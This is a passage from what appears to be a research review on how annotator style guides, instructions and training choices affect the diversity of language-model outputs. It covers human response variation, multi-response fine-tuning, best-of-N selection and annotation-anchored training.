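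| OpenAssistant | About 70,000 assistant messages | Volunteers, a few of them very active | Public guidelines, peer review and ranking |
| Dolly | Over 15,000 records | Thousands of Databricks employees | Eight categories and limits on sources |
| No Robots | 10,000 demonstrations | Skilled annotators | Human authorship |

### From human writers to model writers

Kilcher and colleagues observed that by 2023 most open instruction datasets consisted of material generated by language models. Vicuna, for example, paired people's prompts with a model's responses. Kilcher's group considered such data limited in complexity and creativity, and instructed contributors in their guidelines not to paste in text from ChatGPT. But they trained one of their own models on a mixture that included half of the Vicuna dataset, Dolly and several other datasets, so no single style guide describes the responses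 that model was trained to imitate.

Zhou and colleagues found that people tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 model-written examples. This is evidence in favour of human writing, but the training sets also differed in prompts, size and curation, so the comparison doesn't show that people write better references than models do.

Meta's staff compared 180 human-written responses with outputs from their own fine-tuned model and were surprised to find that the model's were often as good, so they decided to put more of the annotation effort into preference judgements. They also stopped collecting safety demonstrations after a few thousand, having noticed that the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

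Meta also had the model write some of its own references, by a method called context distillation:

1. Staff put an instruction in front of a risky prompt, such as a request to answer as a responsible and respectful assistant.
2. The model wrote a response under that instruction.
3. A reward model compared this response with the model's original answer, and Meta kept it only if it scored higher.
4. Meta deleted the instruction and trained the model to give the new response to the prompt alone.

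The model generates responses under a style guide *g*, sampling from *p*(*y* | *x*, *g*), and then learns to produce the same responses without *g*. Some of Meta's instructions contained a template for a whole category of prompts. The template for misinformation was a refutation, then context with evidence, then an invitation to read further.

*Llama 2* gives an example of a safety instruction making an answer worse. Asked whether the Republican Party's elephant stands for being fat and lazy, the model originally explained that the symbol came from a nineteenth-century cartoon by Thomas Nast. With the safety instruction, it left out the history and objected to political stereotyping. Meta found that the instruction could make answers vague and full of generic concerns, so it kept only the responses that the reward model preferred, which is a best-of-two selection by a learned filter.

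Some recent open recipes use models to write almost all of the responses. If a teacher model counts as a writer, the Think version of Olmo 3 had an effective number of writers of at most two, although each teacher's answers may vary. DeepSeek-V4's final student model trained on text it had generated itself, so that stage had no fixed reference responses. People still influence such data through the prompts, the filters and whatever the teachers learned from human writing. We can't tell from these recipes how much human-written material is still used to train closed assistants.

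### What style guides remove

Most developers keep their style guides private. The published rules, and the filters that serve the same purpose, affect openings, tone, hedging, length and order.

| Rule or filter | Source | Responses it makes rarer |
|---|---|---|
| "some acknowledgment of the question" | Zhou and colleagues | Replies that open with the answer or with a question |
| No answers in the first person | Zhou and colleagues | Anecdotes and personal advice |
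| At least 1,200 characters | Zhou and colleagues | Brief answers |
| "Keep replies concise" | Kilcher and colleagues | Long answers |
| "friendly and approachable manner" | Kilcher and colleagues | Curt or formal answers |
| "at least 2 common viewpoints" | Kilcher and colleagues | One-sided answers to requests for an opinion |
| "first address immediate safety concerns" | *Llama 2* | Replies to dangerous situations that start with anything else |

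Projects differed in which responses they excluded or discouraged. LIMA excluded short answers, at least from Stack Exchange, while OpenAssistant discouraged long ones. When a request was unclear, OpenAssistant's contributors were supposed to ask what the user meant, whereas OpenAI's contractors had to work out the intent or skip the prompt. Models that copied these two datasets perfectly would handle ambiguity differently, and neither would show how often people ask for clarification when the choice is theirs.

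The rules also vary in strictness. LIMA's character limits are absolute, so reweighting the remaining Stack Exchange answers can't restore the short ones. OpenAssistant's "Keep replies concise" leaves each contributor to decide what counts as concise, and several of its other rules don't apply if the user asks for something else. Its broadest rule is to be "consistent in the style and tone of the assistant", which directly targets differences between writers, whereas the guidelines for writing prompts encourage variety.

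OpenAssistant's guidelines asked contributors for concise replies, but its website displayed a progress bar under the text box to encourage longer ones. The guidelines alone would therefore give the wrong impression of what contributors were encouraged to write.

Instructions to contractors can also affect the model through preference training rather than through the demonstrations. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, such as what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because they told contractors to reward "epistemic humility" when judging outputs, and the reward model learned that preference.

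Kilcher and colleagues report that models trained on OpenAssistant data followed the guidelines with "a high degree of consistency". This is some evidence that the guidelines shaped the contributors' replies and, through them, the models' behavior. But polite, cautious answers are also common among people who have never read any guidelines, and the researchers had no comparison group. Many of the prompts have more than one reply, so the dataset could show how much contributors differed while following the guidelines. Measuring how much variation the guidelines removed would also require replies to the same prompts from people who hadn't read them.

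## Studies of human-written text: how much people vary and how instructions narrow them

Annotators who follow the same style guide may write alike because of the guide, or because most people would have answered that way without it. Researchers need several people's responses to the same input to tell which. Collections of this kind exist mainly for short texts, such as translations, summaries and quiz questions.

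### How much people vary on the same input

Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023), in *What Comes Next?*, compared human responses on four tasks, with at least five responses to each input. They measured how far apart two responses to the same input were in three ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Lexical distance: the share of words, or of short runs of words, that the two responses don't have in common.
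- Syntactic distance: the same calculation on parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, instead of words.
- Semantic distance: the cosine distance between the two responses' embeddings.

For example, one person might answer "How is your day?" with "Fantastic, thank you!" and another with "I asked you first". Only "you" appears in both replies, so five of their seven words don't match and the lexical distance is 5/7, or 0.71.

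| Task | Human responses | Variation among people | Variation in the model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into German | 10 for each of 500 sentences | Low | Far too low (Opus-MT) |
| Text simplification | 10 for each of 2,000 sentences | Low | Somewhat too low (Flan-T5) |
| Storytelling | 5 or more for each of 759 prompts | Low in syntax, high in wording and meaning | Moderately too high (GPT-2) |
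| Dialogue | 5 for each of 1,028 conversations | Highest on all three measures | Moderately too high (DialoGPT) |

Giulianelli and colleagues explain the ordering by distinguishing what people choose to say from how they word it. A translator has to preserve the content, so most of the variation is in the wording. Someone replying in a conversation can agree, object or ask a question. A single reference therefore leaves out mainly other wordings in translation, but other ideas in dialogue.

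How the source datasets were collected also affected the ordering. Only two or three annotators replied to each conversation, and those who wrote several replies could deliberately make them different. The stories came from a Reddit forum where writers could read one another's work, which may have made the stories more alike. One prompt asked everyone to set their story in the same fictional world.

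The model results are dated, since the newest of the four models is from 2022, but they are evidence against the idea that maximum-likelihood training always reduces variety. Giulianelli and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on stories from the same forum, and its samples differed from one another more than people's stories did. DialoGPT is a weaker test because they didn't fine-tune it on the dialogue dataset.

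The translation model, Opus-MT, by contrast, varied too little. Ten human translators used six different German phrases for "reacted cautiously", but all ten of the model's samples used the same one. This isn't clear evidence against ordinary cross-entropy, because Opus-MT was trained with label smoothing, which modifies the loss and is known to distort sampled text.

### What a single response leaves out

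For *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a test of output diversity, eight of the researchers answered 100 prompts that they expected to have many good answers. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different models. Asked for a winner of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize, they gave seven different names. Only one of the 28 pairs of answers matched, for an estimated collision probability of about 0.04. Zhang and colleagues consider these answers an approximate lower bound on human diversity because all eight people worked or studied at the same institution. But they chose the prompts to bring out differences, so people may vary less on ordinary requests.

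People who agree on an answer can still explain it quite differently, which *LiTEx* (2025) calls within-label variation. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, using the VariErr dataset. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each judgement in their own words. The table shows the average similarity of their explanations.

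| Judgements | Overlap in single words | Overlap in two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 35% | 12% |
| Three against one | 35% | 11% |
| Two against two | 31% | 9% |

Whether annotators agreed on a judgement made little difference to how similarly they worded their explanations. Some gave similar explanations for different judgements. A dataset that records one correct answer with one explanation therefore omits much of this variation, even when everyone would have given the same answer.

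A single reference can also make evaluation unreliable. *References Matter* (2025) examines three datasets with several human summaries of each document, and scores each summary against the others using ROUGE, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 100. On one version of the measure, the human summaries averaged only 25 to 29. On another, the human summaries of a single news article typically differed by about 35 points, while the outputs of all the tested models differed by less than 20.

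When the researchers scored models against one randomly chosen summary per document, the ranking often depended on which summaries they drew, even though each test covered between 48 and 489 documents. Measures that compare meaning gave more stable rankings. A developer who chooses between fine-tuned models by word overlap with single references could therefore pick a different model if other annotators had written the references.

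Human answers can also be less complete than model-written ones. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), researchers asked survey participants how drone operators should handle their data. The median human answer had 12 words and one theme, compared with 31 words and four themes for model-written answers. Yet the human answers were less alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.54 for the model-written ones. Length may explain part of that difference, since longer answers that cover several themes are more likely to overlap.

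### How much agreement comes from the instructions

Crowdworkers usually see a few examples before they start writing. Parmar and colleagues found the most common word pattern in the examples given in the instructions for each of 14 language-understanding datasets, most of them for question answering. On average, 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the items crowdworkers then wrote had that pattern. In Quoref, a dataset about working out whom or what a text refers to, about 59% of the collected questions asked for a name in similar words, compared with 36% of the examples.

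These figures alone don't show that the examples caused the repetition, because "How long" is a natural way to start a question about duration. Parmar and colleagues therefore asked graduate students to write questions for two of the datasets, with and without the examples.

| Type of question | Pattern | Share with examples | Share without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of events | "How long" | 68% | 38% |
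| References in a text | "What is the name" | 32% | 8% |

The examples account for 30 of the 68 percentage points in the first row and 24 of the 32 in the second. If the questions were independent, the chance that two randomly chosen questions about duration both followed the pattern would rise from 14% to 46%. The number of patterns fell from ten to four for duration and from nine to five for references. With only ten participants, the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

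Repeated patterns can make models look more capable than they are. Parmar and colleagues trained models only on items with the dominant pattern. They used the smaller of two T5 models, except on the one dataset that needed arithmetic, where they used a specialised model. The average score was 55.9 on test items with the dominant pattern and 42.2 on the rest. Training on all the items narrowed the gap, with averages of 56.4 and 52.4. In the arithmetic dataset, the gap was 44 points after training on the pattern alone and disappeared with the full data. Larger models had smaller gaps.

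In most of these datasets, the patterned text was the question the model received, not the response it learned to write, so the results are more relevant to narrow prompts than to narrow reference responses. But annotators for some assistant datasets, including Llama 2's, wrote both prompts and responses, so instructions could narrow both at once.

Instructions can also increase variety. Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017), in *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, showed workers different examples before asking them to reword sentences. They collected 200 paraphrases per condition, and each worker took part in only one condition.

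| Examples shown | Correct paraphrases | Change from the original sentence (0 to 100) | Distinct paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that changed only words | 90% | 55 | 93% |
| None | 84% | 63 | 95% |
| Two that changed words and grammar | 74% | 68 | 99% |

Workers who saw the more adventurous examples moved further from the original sentence but made more mistakes. The first and last rows differed significantly in correctness and change, but the group without examples didn't differ significantly from the last row. A developer may reasonably accept less variety in return for accuracy. Changing what workers earned a bonus for had little effect. The change score was 69 when the bonus was for an original paraphrase and 68 when it was for matching someone else's.

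*Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance* (2024) lists three other methods that made crowdworkers' paraphrases more varied. Researchers gave workers taboo words, showed them unusual paraphrases by other people, or had them reword those paraphrases instead of the original sentences.

The purpose of a writing task can change a person's style. *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) used a dataset in which workers read the first four sentences of another person's story and wrote both a sensible ending and an incoherent one. Because the same worker wrote both endings, differences between writers can't explain differences between the two kinds of ending. A simple classifier given only one ending, without the story, correctly labeled it as sensible or incoherent 64.5% of the time, compared with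 50% by chance.

The classifier did slightly better, at 68.5%, at distinguishing sensible endings to other people's stories from endings that people wrote for their own. People's endings to their own stories averaged 11 words, while the sensible endings to other people's stories averaged 8.75. Some of these differences may come from reviewers, who kept only the new endings that met their standards. The incoherent endings also contained more negative words, such as "hates", so the classifier was using content as well as style. Still, an annotator who is paid to answer an invented prompt may write differently from someone answering a friend's question.

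The evidence that written guidelines make people's writing more alike is weaker than the evidence for examples or task design. In *References Matter*, summaries written under detailed guidelines were more alike than those in the other two datasets. The researchers suspect the guidelines caused this, but the datasets also differed in genre and length.

### How much is personal style

A population's answers can vary because each person is inconsistent or because different people have different habits. If *p*ₐ(*y*) is the probability that writer *a* gives response *y*, and π is the average over *M* writers, then

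$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_a\sum_y p_a(y)^2}_{\text{same writer twice}} - \underbrace{\sum_y \pi(y)^2}_{\text{two random writers}} = \sum_y \mathrm{Var}_a\big(p_a(y)\big)$$

The first term is the chance that one person gives the same response on two independent occasions, and the second is the population's collision probability. The difference between them measures how much habits vary from person to person.

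If every annotator used the three openings in the earlier proportions of 60%, 30% and 10%, both terms would be 0.46 and the difference would be zero. If the overall split were the same but each annotator always used a single opening of their own, the first term would be 1 and the difference would be 0.54. The choice of car is probably closer to the second case, since Zhang and colleagues expect each person to keep recommending the same car.

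A population can have the same distribution of openings whether each person varies their openings or each has a fixed habit. In either case, a developer who chose a new annotator at random for every prompt would give the model the same target. But if only five people wrote the data, they could represent the population well only if each varied their openings.

Most datasets don't include several answers by one person to the same prompt, so researchers look for habits across different prompts. Geva and colleagues gave a model the identity of each question's author. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, wasn't statistically significant.

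The model also recognised authors well from the text alone in CommonsenseQA, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91 for the five most prolific authors, but the scores for MNLI were below 0.5. Prolific authors were generally easier to recognise, perhaps partly because the model had more of their text to learn from.

Accuracy dropped for all five groups of less prolific authors that Geva and colleagues held out of training in OpenBookQA, but for only two of five groups in CommonsenseQA and three of five in MNLI. Differences in question difficulty between authors could have contributed to these results.

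*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) controlled for subject matter better, because the four VariErr annotators had explained judgements about the same sentence pairs. A classifier using features such as length and sentence count identified the author of a single explanation 50% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The best classifier using embeddings reached about 57%. Averaging the embeddings of 50 explanations by the same person raised accuracy to 96%. The embeddings also included the judgements themselves, which differed between annotators and contributed to this accuracy.

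A person's style may therefore be hard to see in one reference but clear in a collection of them. SFT combines references across prompts, so it can pick up these habits. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary SFT on one annotator's explanations reproduced that person's habits better than prompting a model with examples did.

Annotators' habits affect their reasoning as well as their phrasing. In another dataset, Hong and colleagues compared four annotators who had explained the same 115 sentence pairs. One relied on inferences from background knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in 16%.

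Personal style is weaker when people start from a model's draft. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited model-written text and also wrote unaided. Their edited texts were more similar to other participants' edited texts than to their own unaided writing, by 1.14 standard deviations. A dataset whose annotators edit model drafts may therefore be much less varied than the number of annotators suggests.

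### From short texts to assistant responses

Assistants often write several hundred words, with headings, lists, caveats and a closing offer of help. The summaries in *References Matter* average 12 to 52 tokens, depending on the dataset, and many of the human answers in NoveltyBench are a word or two. Stories can be much longer, but people don't write them to help someone who asked a question.

It isn't clear whether people's long responses would vary more or less than their short ones. Longer responses give writers more chances to show their habits, and may help identify an author the way a collection of short texts does. But they can also cover several alternatives, so two people who would suggest different dishes in a one-sentence reply might both mention an omelette, a frittata and a curry in a page-long one.

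*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the closest data on how much people's written replies to assistant prompts vary. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, but they chose among responses and sometimes explained their choice rather than writing their own. OpenAssistant has human-written replies, but few per message, and all the writers worked under the same guidelines.

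Research on detecting machine-written text hasn't filled the gap either. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) reviewed 73 studies and found none that isolated the effect of writing conditions on how machine-like a text appears while keeping its origin the same. Researchers usually took human texts from convenient sources, without controlling the task or the editorial rules. Kirichenko's main experiment varied the conditions for models, not for people.

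A direct test would randomly assign writers to work with or without a style guide and give both groups the same assistant prompts. If some writers answered the prompts again several weeks later, researchers could separate differences between people from each person's inconsistency.

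## Training experiments that vary the number of responses and examples

If one sampled response per prompt is enough to teach a model how much answers vary, extra responses should improve its predictions without making its outputs much more varied. Researchers can test this by changing the number of responses per prompt. They can also change the total number of examples to see whether the diversity of the model's outputs moves towards that of its training data.

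### How many responses to collect for each prompt

Amin and colleagues compare ordinary fine-tuning with multi-response training, which averages the loss over *K* references for each prompt. They start from the earlier variance formula for a dataset with *N* prompts:

$$\frac{V_x}{N} + \frac{V_{y\mid x}}{NK}$$

Extra responses reduce only the response part of the variance, on the right. If the two parts are equal with one response per prompt, even unlimited responses to the same prompts can only halve the variance.

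Prompts and responses also cost different amounts. If a prompt costs *C*ₚ, a response costs *C*ᵣ and the budget is *B*, the developer can afford *B*/(*C*ₚ + *KC*ᵣ) prompts. The variance is then

$$\frac{(C_p + K C_r)\,(V_x + V_{y\mid x}/K)}{B}$$

A larger *K* raises the first factor, because the budget covers fewer prompts, and lowers the second. The variance is smallest at

$$K^\star = \sqrt{\frac{V_{y\mid x}}{V_x}\cdot\frac{C_p}{C_r}}$$

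For CodeContests, a collection of programming problems, Amin and colleagues estimate that the response variance is 1.102 times the prompt variance. If a prompt costs ten times as much as a response, the best number of responses per prompt is √(1.102 × 10), or about 3.3. Using three responses per prompt gives 23% less variance than using one for the same money. The best number grows with the square root of the cost ratio, so it doubles only when a prompt costs 40 times as much as a response.

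When responses to the same prompt vary little, one response per prompt is best. Two are better than one only if the variance ratio is more than 2*C*ᵣ/*C*ₚ, which is 0.2 in this example. The ratio for Nectar, a dialogue dataset, is 0.122, so a developer with these costs would do better to buy new prompts than second responses.

Amin and colleagues checked the formula in a simulation where they knew the true distribution. They trained small neural networks to predict a number from five inputs, and each set of inputs had three equally likely kinds of answer. A prompt cost four times as much as a response, so the same budget could cover 80 prompts with one response each or 20 prompts with sixteen each. The networks predicted new data best with about six to eight responses per prompt, close to the formula's optimum of 5.3.

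### Two responses instead of one

In a more realistic test, Amin and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 instruction model on four datasets that have several candidate responses per prompt. They used between 800 and 1,600 training prompts per dataset and randomly kept either one or two candidates for each prompt. The table shows the average loss per token on held-out references and the best number of responses per prompt if a prompt costs ten times as much as a response.

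| Dataset | Response variance ÷ prompt variance | Best number | Loss with one response | Loss with two | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 1.102 | 3.32 | 0.792 | 0.712 | 10.1% |
| Gold (instructions) | 0.751 | 2.74 | 1.556 | 1.515 | 2.6% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 0.136 | 1.17 | 1.052 | 1.038 | 1.3% |
| Nectar (dialogue) | 0.122 | 1.10 | 0.909 | 0.893 | 1.8% |

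The two datasets with more variable responses gained the most, as the formula predicts. But Nectar gained more than UltraFeedback despite having a slightly lower ratio, and four datasets are too few to establish a trend.

These gains don't show that a second response helps more than a new prompt. Both runs used the same prompts, so the two-response run had twice as many distinct prompt-response pairs. Amin and colleagues also gave both runs the same number of updates, so the one-response model saw each reference twice as often. They consider this a conservative test of multi-response training, but repetition can raise held-out loss, so some of the gain may come from less memorisation. To find out how best to divide a fixed number of responses among prompts, researchers would have to compare, for example, 800 prompts with two responses each and 1,600 prompts with one.

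On Gold, Amin and colleagues trained models with up to sixteen responses per prompt. They also trained models on the responses that a reward model rated highest. In the next table, diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of sixteen outputs for the same prompt.

| Responses kept, out of 64 | Loss, random choice | Diversity, random choice | Loss, highest-rated | Diversity, highest-rated |
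|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.556 | 0.301 | 1.602 | 0.259 |
| 2 | 1.515 | 0.308 | 1.552 | 0.261 |
| 4 | 1.488 | 0.304 | 1.534 | 0.257 |
| 8 | 1.462 | 0.296 | 1.509 | 0.239 |
| 16 | 1.441 | 0.287 | 1.483 | 0.240 |

With random selection, the loss fell each time the number of responses doubled, and the same was true of six other models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Output diversity hardly changed, and was slightly higher for the model trained on one response per prompt than for the model trained on sixteen. Amin and colleagues call single-response training a "mode lottery" because the dataset may contain only some of the acceptable kinds of answer, but this did not appear to make models narrower overall. The results fit the theory that a single random response gives a noisier estimate of the same target, not a narrower target.

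The result would be more informative if compared with the diversity of the references. A score of 0.30 could be too high or too low, depending on how much the 64 candidates differ. Small open models generated the references in Gold, so the result also doesn't show how well a model learns the variety in human responses.

### Paraphrased prompts as a substitute for extra responses

Amin and colleagues tested whether near-duplicate prompts can substitute for extra responses. They used MOSAIC-1K, 1,000 tasks in code, reasoning, creative writing and advice that they generated with Claude Opus 4.7. Each task has four versions of the prompt and four responses to each version.

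| Training data for each task | Pairs | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one response | 1 | 1.691 |
| One prompt, four responses | 4 | 1.622 |
| Four versions of the prompt, with a different kind of response to each | 4 | 1.616 |
| Four versions of the prompt, with near-duplicate responses | 4 | 1.630 |
| Four versions of the prompt, four responses to each | 16 | 1.566 |

Training on four versions of a prompt, each with a different response, worked about as well as training on four responses to one prompt. A developer with many similar prompts may therefore gain little from collecting several responses to each.

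Amin and colleagues conclude that paraphrases act like extra responses only if they add different kinds of answer. The figures give this limited support, because near-duplicate responses lowered the loss by 0.061, about four fifths of the 0.075 reduction from distinct ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from something other than varied answers, perhaps from seeing the task worded in several ways.

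Some versions of a prompt also have different requirements. In a task about counting the ways to climb a staircase, each of the four versions specifies a different algorithm. A good response to one version would be a poor one to another, so the versions don't share a single distribution of acceptable answers.

### Keeping only the highest-rated response

Best-of-*N* selection, which keeps only the highest-rated of *N* candidates, permanently shifts the target towards whichever kind of response dominates the top ratings.

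The dominant kind can be rare and even bad on average. Suppose 90% of candidates are plain answers that always score 5. The other 10% are jokes, of which one in ten scores 10 and the rest score 0. Jokes average 1 point, but the best candidate would be a joke about 15% of the time with 16 candidates, about 47% with 64 and about 92% with 256.

In Amin and colleagues' simulation, increasing the pool from 8 candidates to 128 strengthened the bias. In all four datasets in their language-model experiments, training on the single highest-rated response gave a higher held-out loss than training on a random one. Keeping more responses didn't remove the gap in loss between highest-rated and random selection in the Gold figures, where it was 0.046 with one response per prompt and still 0.042 with sixteen.

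A model with a higher loss here matches the candidates less closely, but its answers may not be worse. When the reward model scored sixteen outputs per prompt on Gold, the highest score for each prompt averaged 13.0 for the model trained on the highest-rated response and 10.6 for the model trained on a random one. A developer who trusts the reward model might prefer the model trained on the highest-rated response, despite its higher loss.

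This kind of selection made outputs more alike on Gold but not on CodeContests. On CodeContests, the model trained on the highest-rated solution had a diversity score of 0.371, compared with 0.326 for the model trained on a random solution. It solved 15% of the test problems within sixteen attempts, compared with 14%, and with two training solutions per problem the figures were 19% and 17%. The test set had only 100 problems, so the differences in problems solved could easily be due to chance.

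Selecting for variety also filters the candidate responses. Amin and colleagues tried a method that picks responses unlike those it has already picked. With sixteen responses per prompt on Gold, it raised output diversity to 0.333, compared with 0.287 for random selection. Such a method can ensure that a small selection includes every kind of answer, but it may also make rare kinds more common than they are among the candidates.

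### Do several references to one prompt interfere?

Prefix-conditioned SFT, a method presented at ACL 2026, is based on the view that several references for one prompt interfere with one another and reduce diversity. This seems to conflict with Amin and colleagues' argument for training on several responses per prompt.

Updates from different references oppose one another, both when the references answer the same prompt and when they answer similar prompts. The model learns the proportions of different kinds of answer from these opposing updates. They would make the model too narrow only if it ended up producing fewer kinds of answer than the references contain, for instance because training stopped before the updates balanced.

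Amin and colleagues' figures show little sign of this interference. On CodeContests, diversity was 0.326 with one random response per problem and 0.330 with four. On Gold, it fell by about 5% between one response and sixteen. Interference could have caused that small drop, but the model could also have been learning to match references that were less varied than its earlier outputs.

The two sides could settle the question with an experiment that varies only how many references share a prompt, keeping the number of distinct pairs and the number of updates fixed. Researchers would train each version with and without a prefix that distinguishes the references, then divide the collision probability of the model's outputs by that of held-out references to the same prompts. If there is interference, this ratio should rise above 1 as more references share a prompt, and the prefix should bring it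 back down. If the model copies its data faithfully, the ratio should stay near 1 with or without the prefix. Both sides would also need to use the same measure of similarity.

### Training on people's answers

Skobelev and colleagues compared models directly with their targets, using the collision ratio, which is above 1 when a model is too uniform.

The first experiment used two artificial languages with known next-token probabilities. It covered 100 dataset sizes for each language, with 100 small models trained at each size, for a total of 20,000 models.

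In one language, the models started from random weights and were far too varied, with an average ratio of about 0.24. They were still too varied after training on the smallest datasets (about 32,000 sequences), but too narrow after training on most of the larger ones. In the other language, Skobelev and colleagues first trained the models to favour 32 common tokens. This gave a starting ratio of about 5.2, which fell only to about 4.5 after fine-tuning on 500 sequences. More data moved the models towards the target in both languages.

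Limited data therefore made many of these models too narrow. Most of the excess came from differences between runs and from squared bias. A bias towards already common tokens never accounted for more than 31% of the excess.

The second experiment used three opinion surveys: the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, both from the United States, and the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. Each prompt listed a person's characteristics, such as age, sex, region and education, followed by a survey question with lettered options. The reference was the letter that one real respondent with those characteristics had chosen. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models by training a small set of added weights. The table shows the models' median collision ratios before this training.

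| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 |

If two people with the same description agree 40% of the time, then at a ratio of 2.28, two answers from the model agree 91% of the time. Three of the four models gave answers that were much too uniform in every survey. The fourth, Qwen3.5 2B, was already about as varied as people.

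Small amounts of training data made Qwen3.5 2B worse. Its ratio rose as high as 2.22 on the General Social Survey, 1.39 on the World Values Survey and 1.34 on the American National Election Studies, then fell as the dataset grew. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of the human level for all four models in all three surveys, at checkpoints that Skobelev and colleagues chose by early stopping. After three complete passes through the full datasets of 1.5 to 4.7 million examples, the ratios were between 0.99 and 1.02.

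The result at 3,000 examples is strong evidence that models combine information from single references across prompts. Skobelev and colleagues evaluated 18,270 pairs of a General Social Survey question and a demographic group. A dataset of 3,000 answers could include at most a sixth of these pairs, so the models must have learned how much people disagree mainly from other questions and groups.

Skobelev and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned only the answers of the people in the training data. For models trained on the full datasets, median ratios were between 1.03 and 1.08 against people whose answers were not used to train the models or monitor training.

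A model can have the right amount of variety and still favour the wrong answers. If 80% of a group supports a policy, a model that gives the supporting answer 20% of the time has a collision ratio of 1. Skobelev and colleagues therefore also measured the total variation distance between the models' and people's answers. This distance is 0 for a perfect match and 0.6 in this example. The median distance was between 0.32 and 0.76 before training and between 0.06 and 0.11 after training on the full datasets, so the models had learned much of the distribution of people's answers as well as its spread.

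Survey answers are single letters, so Skobelev and colleagues also tested longer responses with CodeNet, a collection of programming problems with many people's solutions to each. They trained the same four models on Python solutions that had passed the problem's tests. Since two programs are rarely identical, they turned each program into a tree that represents its structure and ignores variable names and formatting. If *d* is the smallest number of nodes to add, delete or relabel to turn one tree into the other, the similarity of two programs is

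$$k = 1 - \frac{d}{n_1 + n_2}$$

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the trees. In one pair of solutions, both trees had 34 nodes and two edits made them identical, so their similarity was 1 − 2/68, or 0.97.

| Model | Ratio before training | Ratio after training | Valid Python before | Valid Python after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 95% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43% | 67% |
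| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 14% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99% | 92% |

Training made Gemma 3 4B's programs more varied and those of the two Qwen models less varied, and all three ratios moved closer to 1. The change for Gemma 2 2B was too small to mean much. The ratios count only outputs that are valid Python. Before training, Qwen3.5 4B's default settings made it write out its reasoning first, and few of its outputs were valid. Its starting ratio is therefore a poor guide to how varied its programs would have been without the reasoning.

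CodeNet is also an easier test than ordinary SFT data. It averages several hundred accepted Python solutions per problem, and Skobelev and colleagues tested the models on problems that also appeared in the training data. The experiment shows that models can learn the variety of long responses from many references, but it doesn't show that they can do so from one reference per prompt.

### Instruction data and the variety of stories

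More fine-tuning data can also make a model's output less varied. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, compared released base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote stories that began "Once upon a time". Another language model labeled every story with one word for each of eight features, such as genre, location and the main character's name. The average entropy of these labels measures how much the stories differ in content.

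Base models wrote more varied stories as they got larger, but instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. NoveltyBench had already reported this decline in instruction-tuned models. Springer and colleagues found that asking the models to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories at once, increased variety but didn't close the gap with the base models. When asked for several stories at once, Llama models of different sizes wrote about equally varied stories.

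This comparison can't show that SFT caused the gap, because released instruction-tuned models have usually had preference training too. The base models also received opening words to continue, while the instruction-tuned models received a request for a story. Some of the base models' variety may have come from drifting off topic, which Springer and colleagues say was common.

To isolate the effect of SFT, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them for one pass on the Tulu 3 SFT dataset, which has 939,344 examples. Models that fitted held-out fine-tuning data better wrote less varied stories, and so did models trained on more examples. They suggest that larger models lose more variety because they fit the narrow data more closely.

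Their alternative, annotation-anchored training, separates what a response is about from how the model writes it. If *z* stands for the content, the distribution of responses is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z r(z \mid x)\, q(y \mid x, z)$$

Ordinary SFT learns both *r*, the choice of content, and *q*, the way of writing about it, from the references. Annotation-anchored training learns *q* from the references but keeps the *r* that the model learned in pretraining. It has three steps:

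1. Before pretraining, another language model adds short tags to each passage, such as its topic, its location and the people in it. The new model learns to predict the tags as well as the text.
2. During fine-tuning, tags come between the prompt and the reference response. The loss counts the response but not the tags, except for the names of the tag types in 0.3% of examples, which helps to keep the format stable.
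3. When a user sends a prompt, the model writes its own tags and then a response that fits them. The user sees only the response.

The table shows the average entropy of the story labels.

| | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Annotation-anchored training, without tags when writing | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

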